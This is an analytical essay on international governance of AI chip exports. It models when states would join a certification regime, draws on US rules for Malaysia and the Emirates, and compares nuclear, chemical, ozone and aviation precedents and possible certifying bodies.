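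For a country with little AI industry, V may be very small. Suppose access is worth 10 to it, while its own regulator would cost 30. It would stay out even if membership guaranteed chips. If IAIO inspectors did the monitoring and the country's cost fell to 4, joining would be worthwhile under the lenient exporter, where the benefit would be 6 (60% of 10), but not under the strict one. Trager and colleagues expect the service to reduce a country's cybersecurity costs too.

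Even if membership is cheap, a state may stay out if its companies have a cheaper way to get computing power. A company in a small country can often rent it from an American cloud provider, and an adviser quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* expects the November rule to affect such customers less than companies that want to own chips. So export conditions on hardware give these countries little reason to join. The IAIO plan's import restrictions might matter more to them. If members refused goods whose makers had used AI from uncertified countries, a country with no data centers could still need a certificate to protect its factories' sales.

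### Clubs and free riders

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy, where every country benefits from others' emission cuts and has a reason to leave the cutting to others. Scott Barrett found in the 1990s that treaties without outside penalties tend to attract many members only when cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve on their own. He also showed in *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997) that a credible threat to stop trading with nonmembers can sustain full participation.

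William Nordhaus proposed a milder penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015), a uniform tariff on everything members import from nonmembers. In his modeling, no stable coalition made more than minimal emissions cuts without such a penalty, but a small tariff was enough to hold a large coalition together.

A small tariff, as in Nordhaus's club, can earn money for the country that imposes it, but an AI club that withholds chips costs its exporters sales, so each chipmaking country would prefer that the others refuse to sell. Suppose a sale to an outsider earns one member 10 and creates risks that cost each of the ten members 2. The total harm is 20, but the seller bears only 2 of it, so it sells.

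If members must enforce the trade rules to keep their own certificates, a seller does better to refuse a prohibited sale when its certificate is worth more than the 10 it would gain from the sale. This requires no special punishment, but someone has to notice the sale and be willing to withdraw the seller's certificate. That could be hard if the seller is Taiwan or the United States and every other member needs its chips.

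A chip ban also has a narrower reach than a tariff, because it affects only countries that want chips. The IAIO's proposed import restrictions and the Commerce Department's threat against countries that tolerate evasion are closer to Nordhaus's idea.

### What happens if a large market leaves?

The enforcement requirement that stops members from cheating can also break up the regime. Imagine five countries that trade AI chips and products. The largest is worth 40 to each trading partner, the second 24, and the three small ones 12 each. Membership costs each country 30. Members trade only with members, and outsiders trade only with outsiders. A small member then faces these choices:

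| Situation | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five countries are members | 88 − 30 = 58 | 0 | Stay |
| Another small country has left | 76 − 30 = 46 | 12 | Stay |
| The largest country has left | 48 − 30 = 18 | 40 | Leave |

The regime survives the loss of a small member. If the largest member leaves, the second-largest does better by leaving too, since it gets 40 outside and only 36 − 30 = 6 inside. The remaining members soon follow. All five can then trade freely and no longer pay for membership, so on trade alone each is better off than before. But they lose the protection that the regime was supposed to provide, which the table doesn't count. A large country that cared little about that protection might leave because it expected the others to follow.

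If enforcement were voluntary, the remaining members could keep their certificates and still trade with a country that left. They would have less influence over it but would not have to choose sides. Trager and colleagues think the departure of a few key markets might reduce their stricter agreement to this looser form, if it survived at all.

In the same example, such a regime is hard to start. If only the largest country has joined, a small one would get 40 − 30 = 10 inside and 48 outside, so it stays out. Once the two largest have joined, it would get 64 − 30 = 34 inside and 24 outside, so it joins. A treaty could therefore be set to take effect only after enough large markets had ratified it, so that early members would not cut themselves off from most of the world. In Barrett's analysis of trade sanctions, a minimum membership requirement serves the same purpose.

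Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of aligned countries could start on its own. It could agree faster and share information more easily, and the prospect of this might push others toward a wider agreement. They warn that countries outside the group might see its standards as less legitimate. The group might also be too small to grow. In the five-country example, if the largest country started with one small partner, the second-largest would get 40 + 12 − 30 = 22 by joining and 24 by staying out, so it would not join. With a second small partner, the group would attract both remaining countries. A club of the United States and a few allies could therefore be easy to form but never attract China.

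### If firms can qualify alone

A country has less reason to join if its companies can get chips without it, an objection that Trager and colleagues raise against making exports depend on firm-level monitoring. If companies can obtain a share s of the value through their own approval, the state's test becomes

(p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s) × V > C

If a certificate is both necessary and sufficient for the remaining companies, the state in the first illustration joins only if s is below 70%, or below 50% under the lenient exporter. Politics may make joining less likely than these thresholds suggest, because the companies that qualify first are likely to be the largest. Once they have their chips, they may stop pressing the government to join, and may even prefer it to stay out if joining would benefit their smaller rivals.

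Malaysia comes close to this situation. American-owned buyers there are exempt from the country license, regardless of the quality of Malaysia's own controls. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg that Western companies generally dominate among the country's very large cloud operators and mostly use the capacity themselves. A large part of the Malaysian industry may therefore keep its access whatever the government does. The Malaysian-owned company with 4,000 H100s on order is not exempt, so it needs its government to cooperate with BIS, but it has less influence over the government than Microsoft or Amazon would.

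The Emirates have a similar arrangement. When their export status improved in July 2026, only approved recipients could get chips without a license, so an Emirati start-up outside the list gained no such right. The country as a whole did become eligible for more license exceptions on certain goods that BIS controls because of their possible use in missiles or in chemical and biological weapons (Mondaq, 2026).

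Firm-level approval can also strengthen a government's reason to join if its firms can't qualify unless it does. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company could get National status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, so a data center company that wanted 100,000 chips would have had a strong reason to lobby for one. The objection therefore applies to routes that bypass the state, like the exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia. If firms can qualify only after their government signs, the exporting country gets some control over each firm and the government still has a reason to sign.

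The drawback is delay. BIS could approve a careful Malaysian company within months, but Malaysia's data center bill won't reach Parliament until 2027, and a company could go out of business while it waited for its government to act.

### Did export pressure change what governments did?

The United States and the United Arab Emirates made an open bargain. In May 2025, the White House said the Emirates had committed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against diversion, and to invest in American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. In return, it mainly received American chips. The agreement is good evidence that a wealthy host will make concessions for access, but weaker evidence about what inspection and certification can achieve, because money and military cooperation were also part of the relationship.

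Malaysia's case is less explicit but easier to follow. Its 2025 export controls followed pressure from Washington to stop the flow of chips to China, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wanted to know each site's operator and location. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) adds that 55 of the 117 approved data center projects were already operating.

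Johari spoke four days before BIS announced its new rule, so the rule can't have prompted the plan, but Malaysia was already under renewed scrutiny over the Megaspeed case. The plan's content also suggests foreign pressure. Johari later said that operators would have to declare only chips under American export controls. A government that wanted to know how much AI computing it hosted, or how safely companies were using it, would presumably want to count Huawei's chips too.

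Other parts of the plan seem to serve domestic goals. Malaysia will charge data centers for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use, which helps its power grid but not American export controls. It would probably have wanted the electricity figures anyway, but the chip declarations are much harder to explain without American influence.

The government's position on Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, changed within a week. On 12 November, Johari said he had no plans to investigate it and couldn't see which law he would use. By 18 November, two days after the American announcement, CNA reported that Malaysia was investigating the unit. The timing fits American pressure, but new evidence or a police decision might also explain the change, since Johari referred questions about the police investigation to another minister. He described the choice for buyers in Malaysiakini's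 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*: "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip."

Neighboring governments under the same pressure have offered less. Thailand promised to scrutinize data centers that import high-end chips and to act against any that re-export them. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and was open to "technical dialogue," according to CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*. Singapore and the United States agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access. None of these governments joined an international regime or promised anything about the safety of AI models. They were responding to one powerful exporter that wanted to keep chips from China, so their behavior is better evidence of how states respond to demands to track chips than of how they respond to demands to regulate AI developers.

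Malaysia may not be able to do even the tracking. On 1 December, Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, which customs officials needed to check whether the equipment later left the country. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. BIS could share details from license applications and from the monthly reports on American-owned buyers. Older shipments would be harder to trace, because buyers in Malaysia generally needed no license before November 2026.

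## What happened where other regimes tied trade to inspection or membership?

Governments have made trade depend on inspection or membership for nuclear material, chemicals, ozone-depleting substances and air travel. Nearly every state now belongs to all four regimes, which makes them appealing models for AI. But it is hard to show that the trade conditions caused states to join, because states had other reasons to do so and some of the conditions came after most had joined.

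| Regime | What trade depends on | Who faces the test | Necessary or sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, from 1970 | Inspection of the supplied items | The buyer's state | Necessary |
| Nuclear, from 1992 | Inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities | The buyer's state | Necessary, with an exception for India since 2008 |
| Chemicals | Membership, for the more dangerous chemicals | The buyer's state | Necessary |
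| Ozone | Membership, or a finding that an outsider complies anyway | The trading partner's state | Either one satisfies the rule, but neither guarantees a sale |
| Aviation (US assessment) | A regulator that meets international standards | The airline's home state | Necessary for new routes |

### Nuclear material: from the shipment to the whole state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep nuclear weapons and bound all other members not to acquire them. Article III, printed in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, requires those other members to accept IAEA safeguards to prevent diversion from peaceful uses to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records of its nuclear material with what they find at its plants. The article's second paragraph bars all members from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made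 to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards.

This was oddly generous to states outside the treaty. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states, worked out what the article required of them. According to a conference paper from the United Nations (2005), a buyer outside the treaty had to accept safeguards on the items it received, and could re-export them to another outsider only if that state did the same. The buyer could still run other nuclear plants without inspection, whereas a treaty member had to open all its nuclear material to inspectors. A state that wanted to import a reactor and keep its other nuclear work secret was therefore better off outside the treaty.

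In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test, and other states' attempts to build complete fuel cycles, led the main exporters to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies recounts. The suppliers took another 18 years to make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of future sales, which they did in IAEA's *Statement on full scope safeguards* (1992). The chip equivalent would be to refuse the Malaysian company its 4,000 H100s unless inspectors could see every large data center in Malaysia, including those filled with Huawei chips.

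NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes two exceptions to the rule. Suppliers could still sell what an existing plant needed to operate safely, and the rule did not cover contracts signed by 3 April 1992. Russia used both to supply India. It built two reactors there under a 1988 agreement, and in 2001 it shipped fuel for another plant on safety grounds, over other suppliers' objections.

The 1992 condition can't explain most of the treaty's membership, because well over 100 states had already joined. Even the most important latecomers had joined or agreed to full inspections before the condition was set. South Africa, which had built six bombs and dismantled them, joined in 1991. Argentina and Brazil agreed to full inspections in December of that year, four months before the suppliers acted. All three were also changing their systems of government or had recently done so. India, Pakistan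 and Israel, which had the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons, have never joined.

However, buyers had felt similar pressure from individual suppliers for years. US law had required full inspections since 1978. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of an American cutoff deterred states that depended on the United States from starting weapons programs. Such successes are easy to miss because a state that gives in to the threat never suffers the penalty. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the treaty's growth to American diplomacy and says that closer US partners joined sooner. In both accounts, nuclear supplies mattered as part of a state's wider relationship with the United States. Malaysia's dealings with Washington over chips resemble that pattern more than they resemble a neutral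 certification system.

### Promises of access, and the exception for India

In return, Article IV recognizes members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those able to help to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. It doesn't entitle any member to a particular sale. Suppliers still decide case by case, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group tells them to authorize transfers only after the buyer's government has given formal assurances.

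In the 1990s, Iran was a member in good standing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States persuaded several suppliers not to sell it nuclear technology. Iran complained that this violated Article IV, which covers members' access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 2002, Iran's secret construction of an enrichment plant became public, vindicating the suppliers' suspicion. The episode supports keeping some discretion to refuse certified buyers, though members who had done nothing wrong could reasonably doubt that their own right to access was secure.

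In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India, letting members sell to it even though it had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, and continue its pause on testing. Inspectors still could not enter the military plants.

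Supporters argued that partial inspection of a nuclear-armed state was better than almost none. Opponents pointed out that India could now burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own scarce supply for bombs. The exception also gave a country outside the treaty most of what members had received for giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan wanted the same terms and did not get them, although China kept building reactors there. The suppliers have been stricter about membership in their own group. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that they have refused India and Pakistan each time because neither belongs to the treaty.

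Governments running an AI regime would be tempted to make the same kind of exception if a large, friendly country refused to join. Each exception would raise an outsider's chance of getting chips, giving other countries more reason to wait instead of joining.

### Can the reward make the danger worse?

Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced military threats. He developed the argument in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). Civilian programs train engineers and supply reactors that can make plutonium, which makes a bomb cheaper to build if the government later wants one.

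It is hard to tell whether a state's interest in weapons came before or after it received civilian nuclear help. A government that already wants a bomb may ask for a civilian reactor as cover, and the agreement would then be a result of its plans. Most states that received help never sought weapons. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller accepts that energy programs increase technical ability but argues that they also make a weapons effort easier to detect and give the state more to lose from sanctions.

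Fuhrmann's warning applies more strongly to chips. Turning a power program into a bomb takes further steps, such as separating plutonium, which inspectors can look for. A data center can switch the same H100s from running a hospital's model to running an army's within hours. Miller's reply is also weaker for chips. A power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its supplier can keep making demands, whereas an H100 needs only electricity and maintenance. A scheme that rewards certified countries with large numbers of chips therefore has to rely more on monitoring after delivery.

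### Chemicals: membership as the test

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since April 1997, requires members to declare their relevant chemical plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Belfield describes these inspections as rigorous. But the only condition the trade rules place on a country is membership, and the rules vary with the danger of the chemical.

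Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals with few uses except as weapons, such as sarin. Members may transfer them only to other members, and only for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 includes ingredients with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and mustard gas. The convention has banned members from trading these with non-members since April 2000. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. A non-member can still buy them if its government certifies what they are for, names the end users, and promises not to pass them on.

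The timing of accessions is only weak evidence that trade led states to join. The convention began with 87 members. Roughly 45 more joined in the three years before the Schedule 2 ban took effect, and about 60 have joined since. Some of those 45 may have hurried to join before the ban, but many states join any popular treaty in its first few years.

American chemical manufacturers told the Senate that staying out of the Chemical Weapons Convention could put up to $600 million a year in exports at risk. They lobbied for the treaty even though it would send inspectors into their own plants, whereas American pharmaceutical companies opposed inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate approved the chemical treaty five days before it took effect. The government also had security reasons to join, so the exports may not have been decisive, but the risk of losing them gave a powerful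 industry a reason to support the treaty.

Trade mattered much less to the countries most reluctant to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Libya joined in 2004 as part of a wider settlement over its weapons programs. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of airstrikes. Egypt and North Korea have not joined, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

Syria also shows the weakness of using membership in the Chemical Weapons Convention as the test. It met the test the day it joined, then hid part of its stockpile and used chemical weapons again. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021 but did not agree on steps to restrict exports of certain chemicals to it until 2023. Syria remained a member throughout, so an American exporter who relied on the membership list would have found it eligible.

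The same test shuts out Taiwan, which can't join because most states do not recognize it. Its chemical companies lost the Schedule 2 trade with members regardless of their conduct. An AI regime with such a test would exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### Ozone: a threat that members hardly had to use

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-member countries in 1990 and stopped exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing these chemicals. Members could exempt a non-member country from these restrictions if they found that it was meeting the protocol's limits.

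The negotiators also considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and it left nothing on the board for customs to detect. In 1993, the members decided that such a restriction was not feasible. The IAIO plan's restrictions on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same problem.

Every state has now joined the Montreal Protocol. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article, credits the protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances and treats it as an exception among environmental treaties. Scott Barrett, an economist who studied trade sanctions in climate treaties, gives much of the credit to the trade measures. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and export markets, and once most of the world had joined, staying out made little sense. On this account, members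 rarely had to cut off trade because the threat of doing so was enough to persuade countries to join.

The threat of trade restrictions may not explain why China and India joined the Montreal Protocol. Both stayed out at first and demanded help with the cost of switching to other chemicals. In 1990, the members created a fund with $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The 1993 export ban was also approaching, so the timing doesn't show whether the money or the ban persuaded them. South Korea is better evidence that the trade threat worked, because it exported refrigerators and cars and joined in 1992 without drawing on the fund.

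The protocol also had an unusually easy problem to solve. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that following the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. A country with figures like these has reason to follow the limits without a trade threat. Chemical companies were also already developing substitutes. No government has a comparable estimate for AI safety rules, and a country that gives up advanced chips has no close substitute.

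Rabe (2026) expects recent American hostility to climate policy to damage the Montreal Protocol significantly but not fatally. In the joining model, however, everyone else leaves when the largest market does. The ozone regime may be sturdier than the model suggests because companies have already rebuilt their factories around the new chemicals and gain nothing by going back. AI inspections would lack this protection, since a data center would save money as soon as it stopped admitting inspectors.

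The Montreal Protocol's latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers chemicals that warm the climate. More than 150 states had ratified it by 2026, even though members do not have to stop trading these chemicals with non-members until 2033. These states may be preparing for the ban, or they may trust an institution that has worked for decades.

Enforcement among members of the Montreal Protocol has been fairly gentle. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, members took several years to negotiate a procedure for countries that broke the rules. When Russia missed its deadlines in the 1990s, the other members tied financial help to its progress rather than expelling it. In the same decade, smugglers brought so many CFCs into the United States that officials in Miami ranked them just behind cocaine among illegal imports.

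Scientists eventually detected large-scale cheating on the CFC ban by measuring the air, without having to inspect factories. In 2018, they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An illegal training run releases nothing that a neighboring country could measure in the same way.

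### Aviation: judging the regulator and restricting the airline

In aviation, the importing country imposes the restrictions. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits each state's system for overseeing airlines, airports and crews, and publishes how well the state complies. If an audit finds that a state may be unable to supervise its airlines properly, ICAO can declare a "Significant Safety Concern." ICAO can't ground airlines, but it can organize help. Trager and colleagues describe how experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff in Kyrgyzstan after an audit there in 2016.

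National governments impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO standards. If the regulator fails, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from starting new services to the United States, however good the airlines are. Even if the regulator passes, an airline still needs its own permits to start a new route.

Malaysia failed the FAA's assessment of its aviation regulator in November 2019 and regained its rating in 2022. In the meantime, even a Malaysian airline with an excellent record could do little except press its government to hire and train more inspectors. A Malaysian data center company is in a similar position under the American chip rules of November 2026, which also consider its government's controls. The FAA at least judges regulators against a published international standard, so Malaysia could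 find out what to fix.

When the European Union bans a country's airlines, it can make exceptions for individual ones. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, readmitted four in 2009, including Garuda, the national carrier, and cleared the last of the others in 2018. The early exception was fair to Garuda's passengers and staff. It may also have delayed the other airlines' return by relieving the pressure on Indonesia's government, although those airlines could just have been slower to improve.

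In shipping, ships from a compliant country can face costly inspections and delays if they have called at a noncompliant country's ports, according to Trager and colleagues. This gives shipowners a reason to avoid those ports even without a ban.

### Forty-one accidents and twenty-three

As evidence that regimes like this succeed, Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. The figures come from the Aviation Safety Network's crash database. They probably count only fatal accidents to larger aircraft, since ICAO recorded more than 100 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2019.

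The comparison understates how much safer flying has become. Using commonly quoted estimates of 9 million passengers in 1945 and 4.5 billion in 2019, the increase is closer to 500-fold than many thousandfold. Even so, the number of accidents per passenger fell by a factor of about

(41 ÷ 23) × 500 ≈ 890

But we can't tell from this figure how much of that improvement ICAO caused. Over the same 75 years, airlines replaced piston engines with jets, and engineers introduced better radar, weather forecasts, flight simulators and systems that warn pilots when they are heading for a mountain. Planes also grew larger, so each flight carried more people. 1944 was also a war year, and states signed ICAO's founding convention only on 7 December, so almost all of that year's accidents happened before ICAO existed in any form.

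The audits came later still. The FAA began its assessments in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits began in 1999. If certification makes flying safer, the effect would appear only in the last quarter century or so of the series, and comparing the two endpoints can't reveal it. Chilton and Posner (2018) raise the same objection in *Treaties and Human Rights* to research that credits treaties with improvements in human rights that may reflect long-term trends.

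A better test would compare countries that the FAA downgraded in a given year with similar countries it did not, and track accident rates and the quality of regulators in both groups. Fatal crashes are now so rare that such a study would need many countries and years. Counting unqualified inspectors or overdue safety checks might work better, because those numbers change sooner.

### What do 224 treaty studies show?

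*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, found in a search of about 24,000 records. Only 82 of the studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, roughly the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, to pool studies of outcomes as different as trade flows and child labor.

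Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average. In those other fields, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design feature that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

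The study found that trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had an enforcement mechanism, and that enforcement helped treaties on other subjects. Trager and colleagues combine these findings when they cite the study as evidence that agreements with enforcement linked to trade and finance are the most likely to work. But the study counted any specific penalty that a court or committee could impose as enforcement, not only trade penalties. Neither finding directly tests a safety treaty enforced by withholding exports, though the finding on enforcement is mildly encouraging for one.

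The finding on oversight is less encouraging for an AI regime, because inspection is a form of oversight. It may mean that inspection achieves little unless it is backed by penalties, which would favor the IAIO's link between certificates and trade. It could also mean that governments choose treaties with oversight but no penalties for issues on which they never intended to do much.

A Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is. An effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 has a Z of 4, while an effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 has a Z of only 2. States also choose which treaties to join, and the ones that join may have been improving anyway. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) showed that this can produce false results. They reworked 94 analyses from 16 studies and found that membership in the world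 trade system had a statistically significant "effect" on 34% of outcomes that had little or nothing to do with it, when chance alone should produce about 5%. They found similar false results for a treaty on trade in endangered species. If many of the studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled share this fault, combining them would not remove it.

The study's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, already listed enforcement among the comparisons the team would make, so they had not simply searched their data for a feature that worked. The researchers also found that treaties negotiated among few countries did better than those negotiated among many. That supports starting an AI regime with a small group, although the Montreal Protocol did very well with universal membership.

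### What carries over to chips?

The nuclear suppliers' 1992 change applies well to AI chips. If a condition covers only the shipped chips, a buyer can do its permitted work on them and its forbidden work on other hardware, so an inspector needs to see everything the buyer runs. To keep this affordable, an AI agreement could follow the model of the chemical schedules, requiring membership or full inspection for the largest clusters and an end-use certificate for ordinary orders. It could also borrow the ozone regime's exemption for outsiders who comply, which would give Taiwan a way to take part, and its fund that paid poorer members' costs.

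The aviation penalty is harder to copy for chip exports. When the FAA turns away a foreign airline, American passengers are safer and American airlines may gain customers, but a country that withholds chips loses sales. The IAIO's import restrictions would be closer to the aviation penalty.

Violations would also be harder to detect than in the nuclear regime. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface and find particles of enriched uranium years after someone tried to clean them away. A forbidden training run leaves no comparable trace on the chip once the operator has deleted the files.

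The great powers also shared more goals in the older regimes. Trager and colleagues point out that the permanent members of the UN Security Council all wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons and all wanted safe air travel. On AI, the United States and China see each other as the main rival.

Finally, the older regimes had time to correct their mistakes. The nuclear suppliers took 18 years after India's 1974 nuclear test to agree to require full inspections, and ICAO existed for half a century before its audits became compulsory. A chip regime would have less time, because a data center would replace its chips several times in either period.

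## Who should grant the certificate, and would the system be lawful and fair?

The Malaysian company that ordered 4,000 H100s could get its certificate from the US government, a club of allied governments, an international body, or a private auditor accredited by one of these. BIS has this role under American rules, and Trager and colleagues would give it to the IAIO. Belfield's proposed agency would in practice be closer to a club, because he expects most of its members to be American allies.

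### Four possible certifiers

| | Exporting state | Club of allies | International body | Accredited private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good on smuggling and ownership, weaker on AI safety | Members can pool specialists | Must hire specialists or borrow them from members | Good on data center security, new to checking AI training |
| Independence | Low, because it has chips to sell and a rival to hold back | Low toward rivals, though members may restrain one another | Higher, but large members can put pressure on it | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor |
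| Speed | Can stop a sale in a day, but often slow to approve one | Slower, because members must agree | Slowest to set up | Fast, if enough auditors exist |
| Access to secrets | Has its own intelligence | Members share some intelligence | Gets what members choose to share | Can see a client's records, but not intelligence |
| Acceptance by those judged | Low, except among close allies | Good among members, poor outside | Probably the best, if those judged have a say | Good among companies, less certain among governments |

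Supporters of control by the exporting country see the certificate as part of national defense. If a foreign army used American chips against American forces, the US government would have to answer for it, not an international inspector. The government also has intelligence services that can expose front companies, and it can stop a shipment without consulting a board that includes the buyer's allies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defense against dangerous Chinese AI is for American labs to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the aim is to stay ahead of China, a certifier that treats all careful buyers alike is unsuitable.

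This is a good argument for letting the exporter judge military risks, but not for letting it judge safety. An official who can trace the owner of a shell company may not know whether a customer's new model could help someone plan a biological attack.

Supporters of an international body point out that AI accidents and misuse can cross borders. Trager and colleagues argue that every country therefore has a stake in how the others regulate AI, but many have no real say in it. They also fear a race to the bottom, in which a country with careful regulators loses ground to one that lets developers skip safety tests. If one certifier applied one standard everywhere, each government would know that foreign companies faced the same rules as domestic ones.

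Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, as a success. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, so many governments clearly changed their rules. But money laundering is hard to measure, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody knows how much of it the new rules prevented.

An international body would also struggle to get secret evidence. The IAEA faced this problem after the 1991 Gulf War, when the world learned that Iraq had hidden nuclear sites from the agency's inspectors. The IAEA began to consider material from national intelligence services. It restricted that material to a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements, and let governments brief its director general in private. Trager and colleagues think similar procedures would help the IAIO, though leading AI states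 would still withhold some information. A state could also recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but other states would then find the recommendation less convincing.

A club has the advantage that allies are more willing to accept one another's judgment without seeing the evidence. But allies don't always want the same controls. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* (in Arabic) reports that the Dutch foreign minister, on a visit to Beijing, said export controls were his country's own decision and opposed an American bill to tighten limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that the most advanced chip plants depend on, so a club would need Dutch agreement.

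Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the company they judge chooses and pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal and that regulators can reduce the problem. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Factories in Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, but in the experiment auditors were assigned to some factories at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI regime could copy all three changes. If the Malaysian company paid its fee into a fund and BIS or the IAIO picked the auditor, the auditor would have little reason to please the company.

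### Who could do the certifying now?

Governments already employ some people with relevant skills. Belfield lists AI safety institutes or similar offices in ten countries and the European Union as members of an international network in 2024. These offices test AI models, so they could help write a safety standard, but checking who rents chips in a Malaysian data center takes different skills. The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is, so the two could work together without a new law.

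Private auditing of AI is also growing in the United States. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, and California has a registry for AI auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor (Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary. Nvidia signed it, but no foreign data center company did.

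None of these bodies appears to decide whether a company may receive chips. In the current export rules, the closest equivalent to a private certifier is the laboratory that tests chips bound for China, but it does not assess the buyer. An exporting government could fairly easily start using outside auditors by accepting their reports as evidence in license applications. It would first need to specify what the auditors should check, because an audit of a developer's safety policy does not cover a data center's customers.

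### Who would sit on the IAIO's board?

Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be part of the United Nations, an independent nonprofit, or a partnership between governments and private groups. A nonprofit might be quicker to set up. ICANN, the private organization that manages the internet's domain names, has done its technical job well without a founding treaty, but governments that want more influence over it often question its legitimacy. A treaty can also be quick if governments want one. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding treaty in about a month.

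They suggest modeling the board partly on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. An AI version would give the leading AI states a reason to take part and would adjust as other countries caught up. The proposed board would also include states without frontier AI, technical experts and civil society groups. One way to stop industry from dominating such a body is to divide its members into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal votes, as the Forest Stewardship Council does for wood certification.

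The voting rule may matter more than the number of seats. Suppose the IAIO had a board of 30, with ten seats for the leading AI states, and needed a two-thirds majority to withdraw a certificate. The ten could protect one of their own with just one ally, because 11 votes against would leave only 19 of the 20 needed. If the board worked by consensus, the United States or China could block the withdrawal of any country's certificate.

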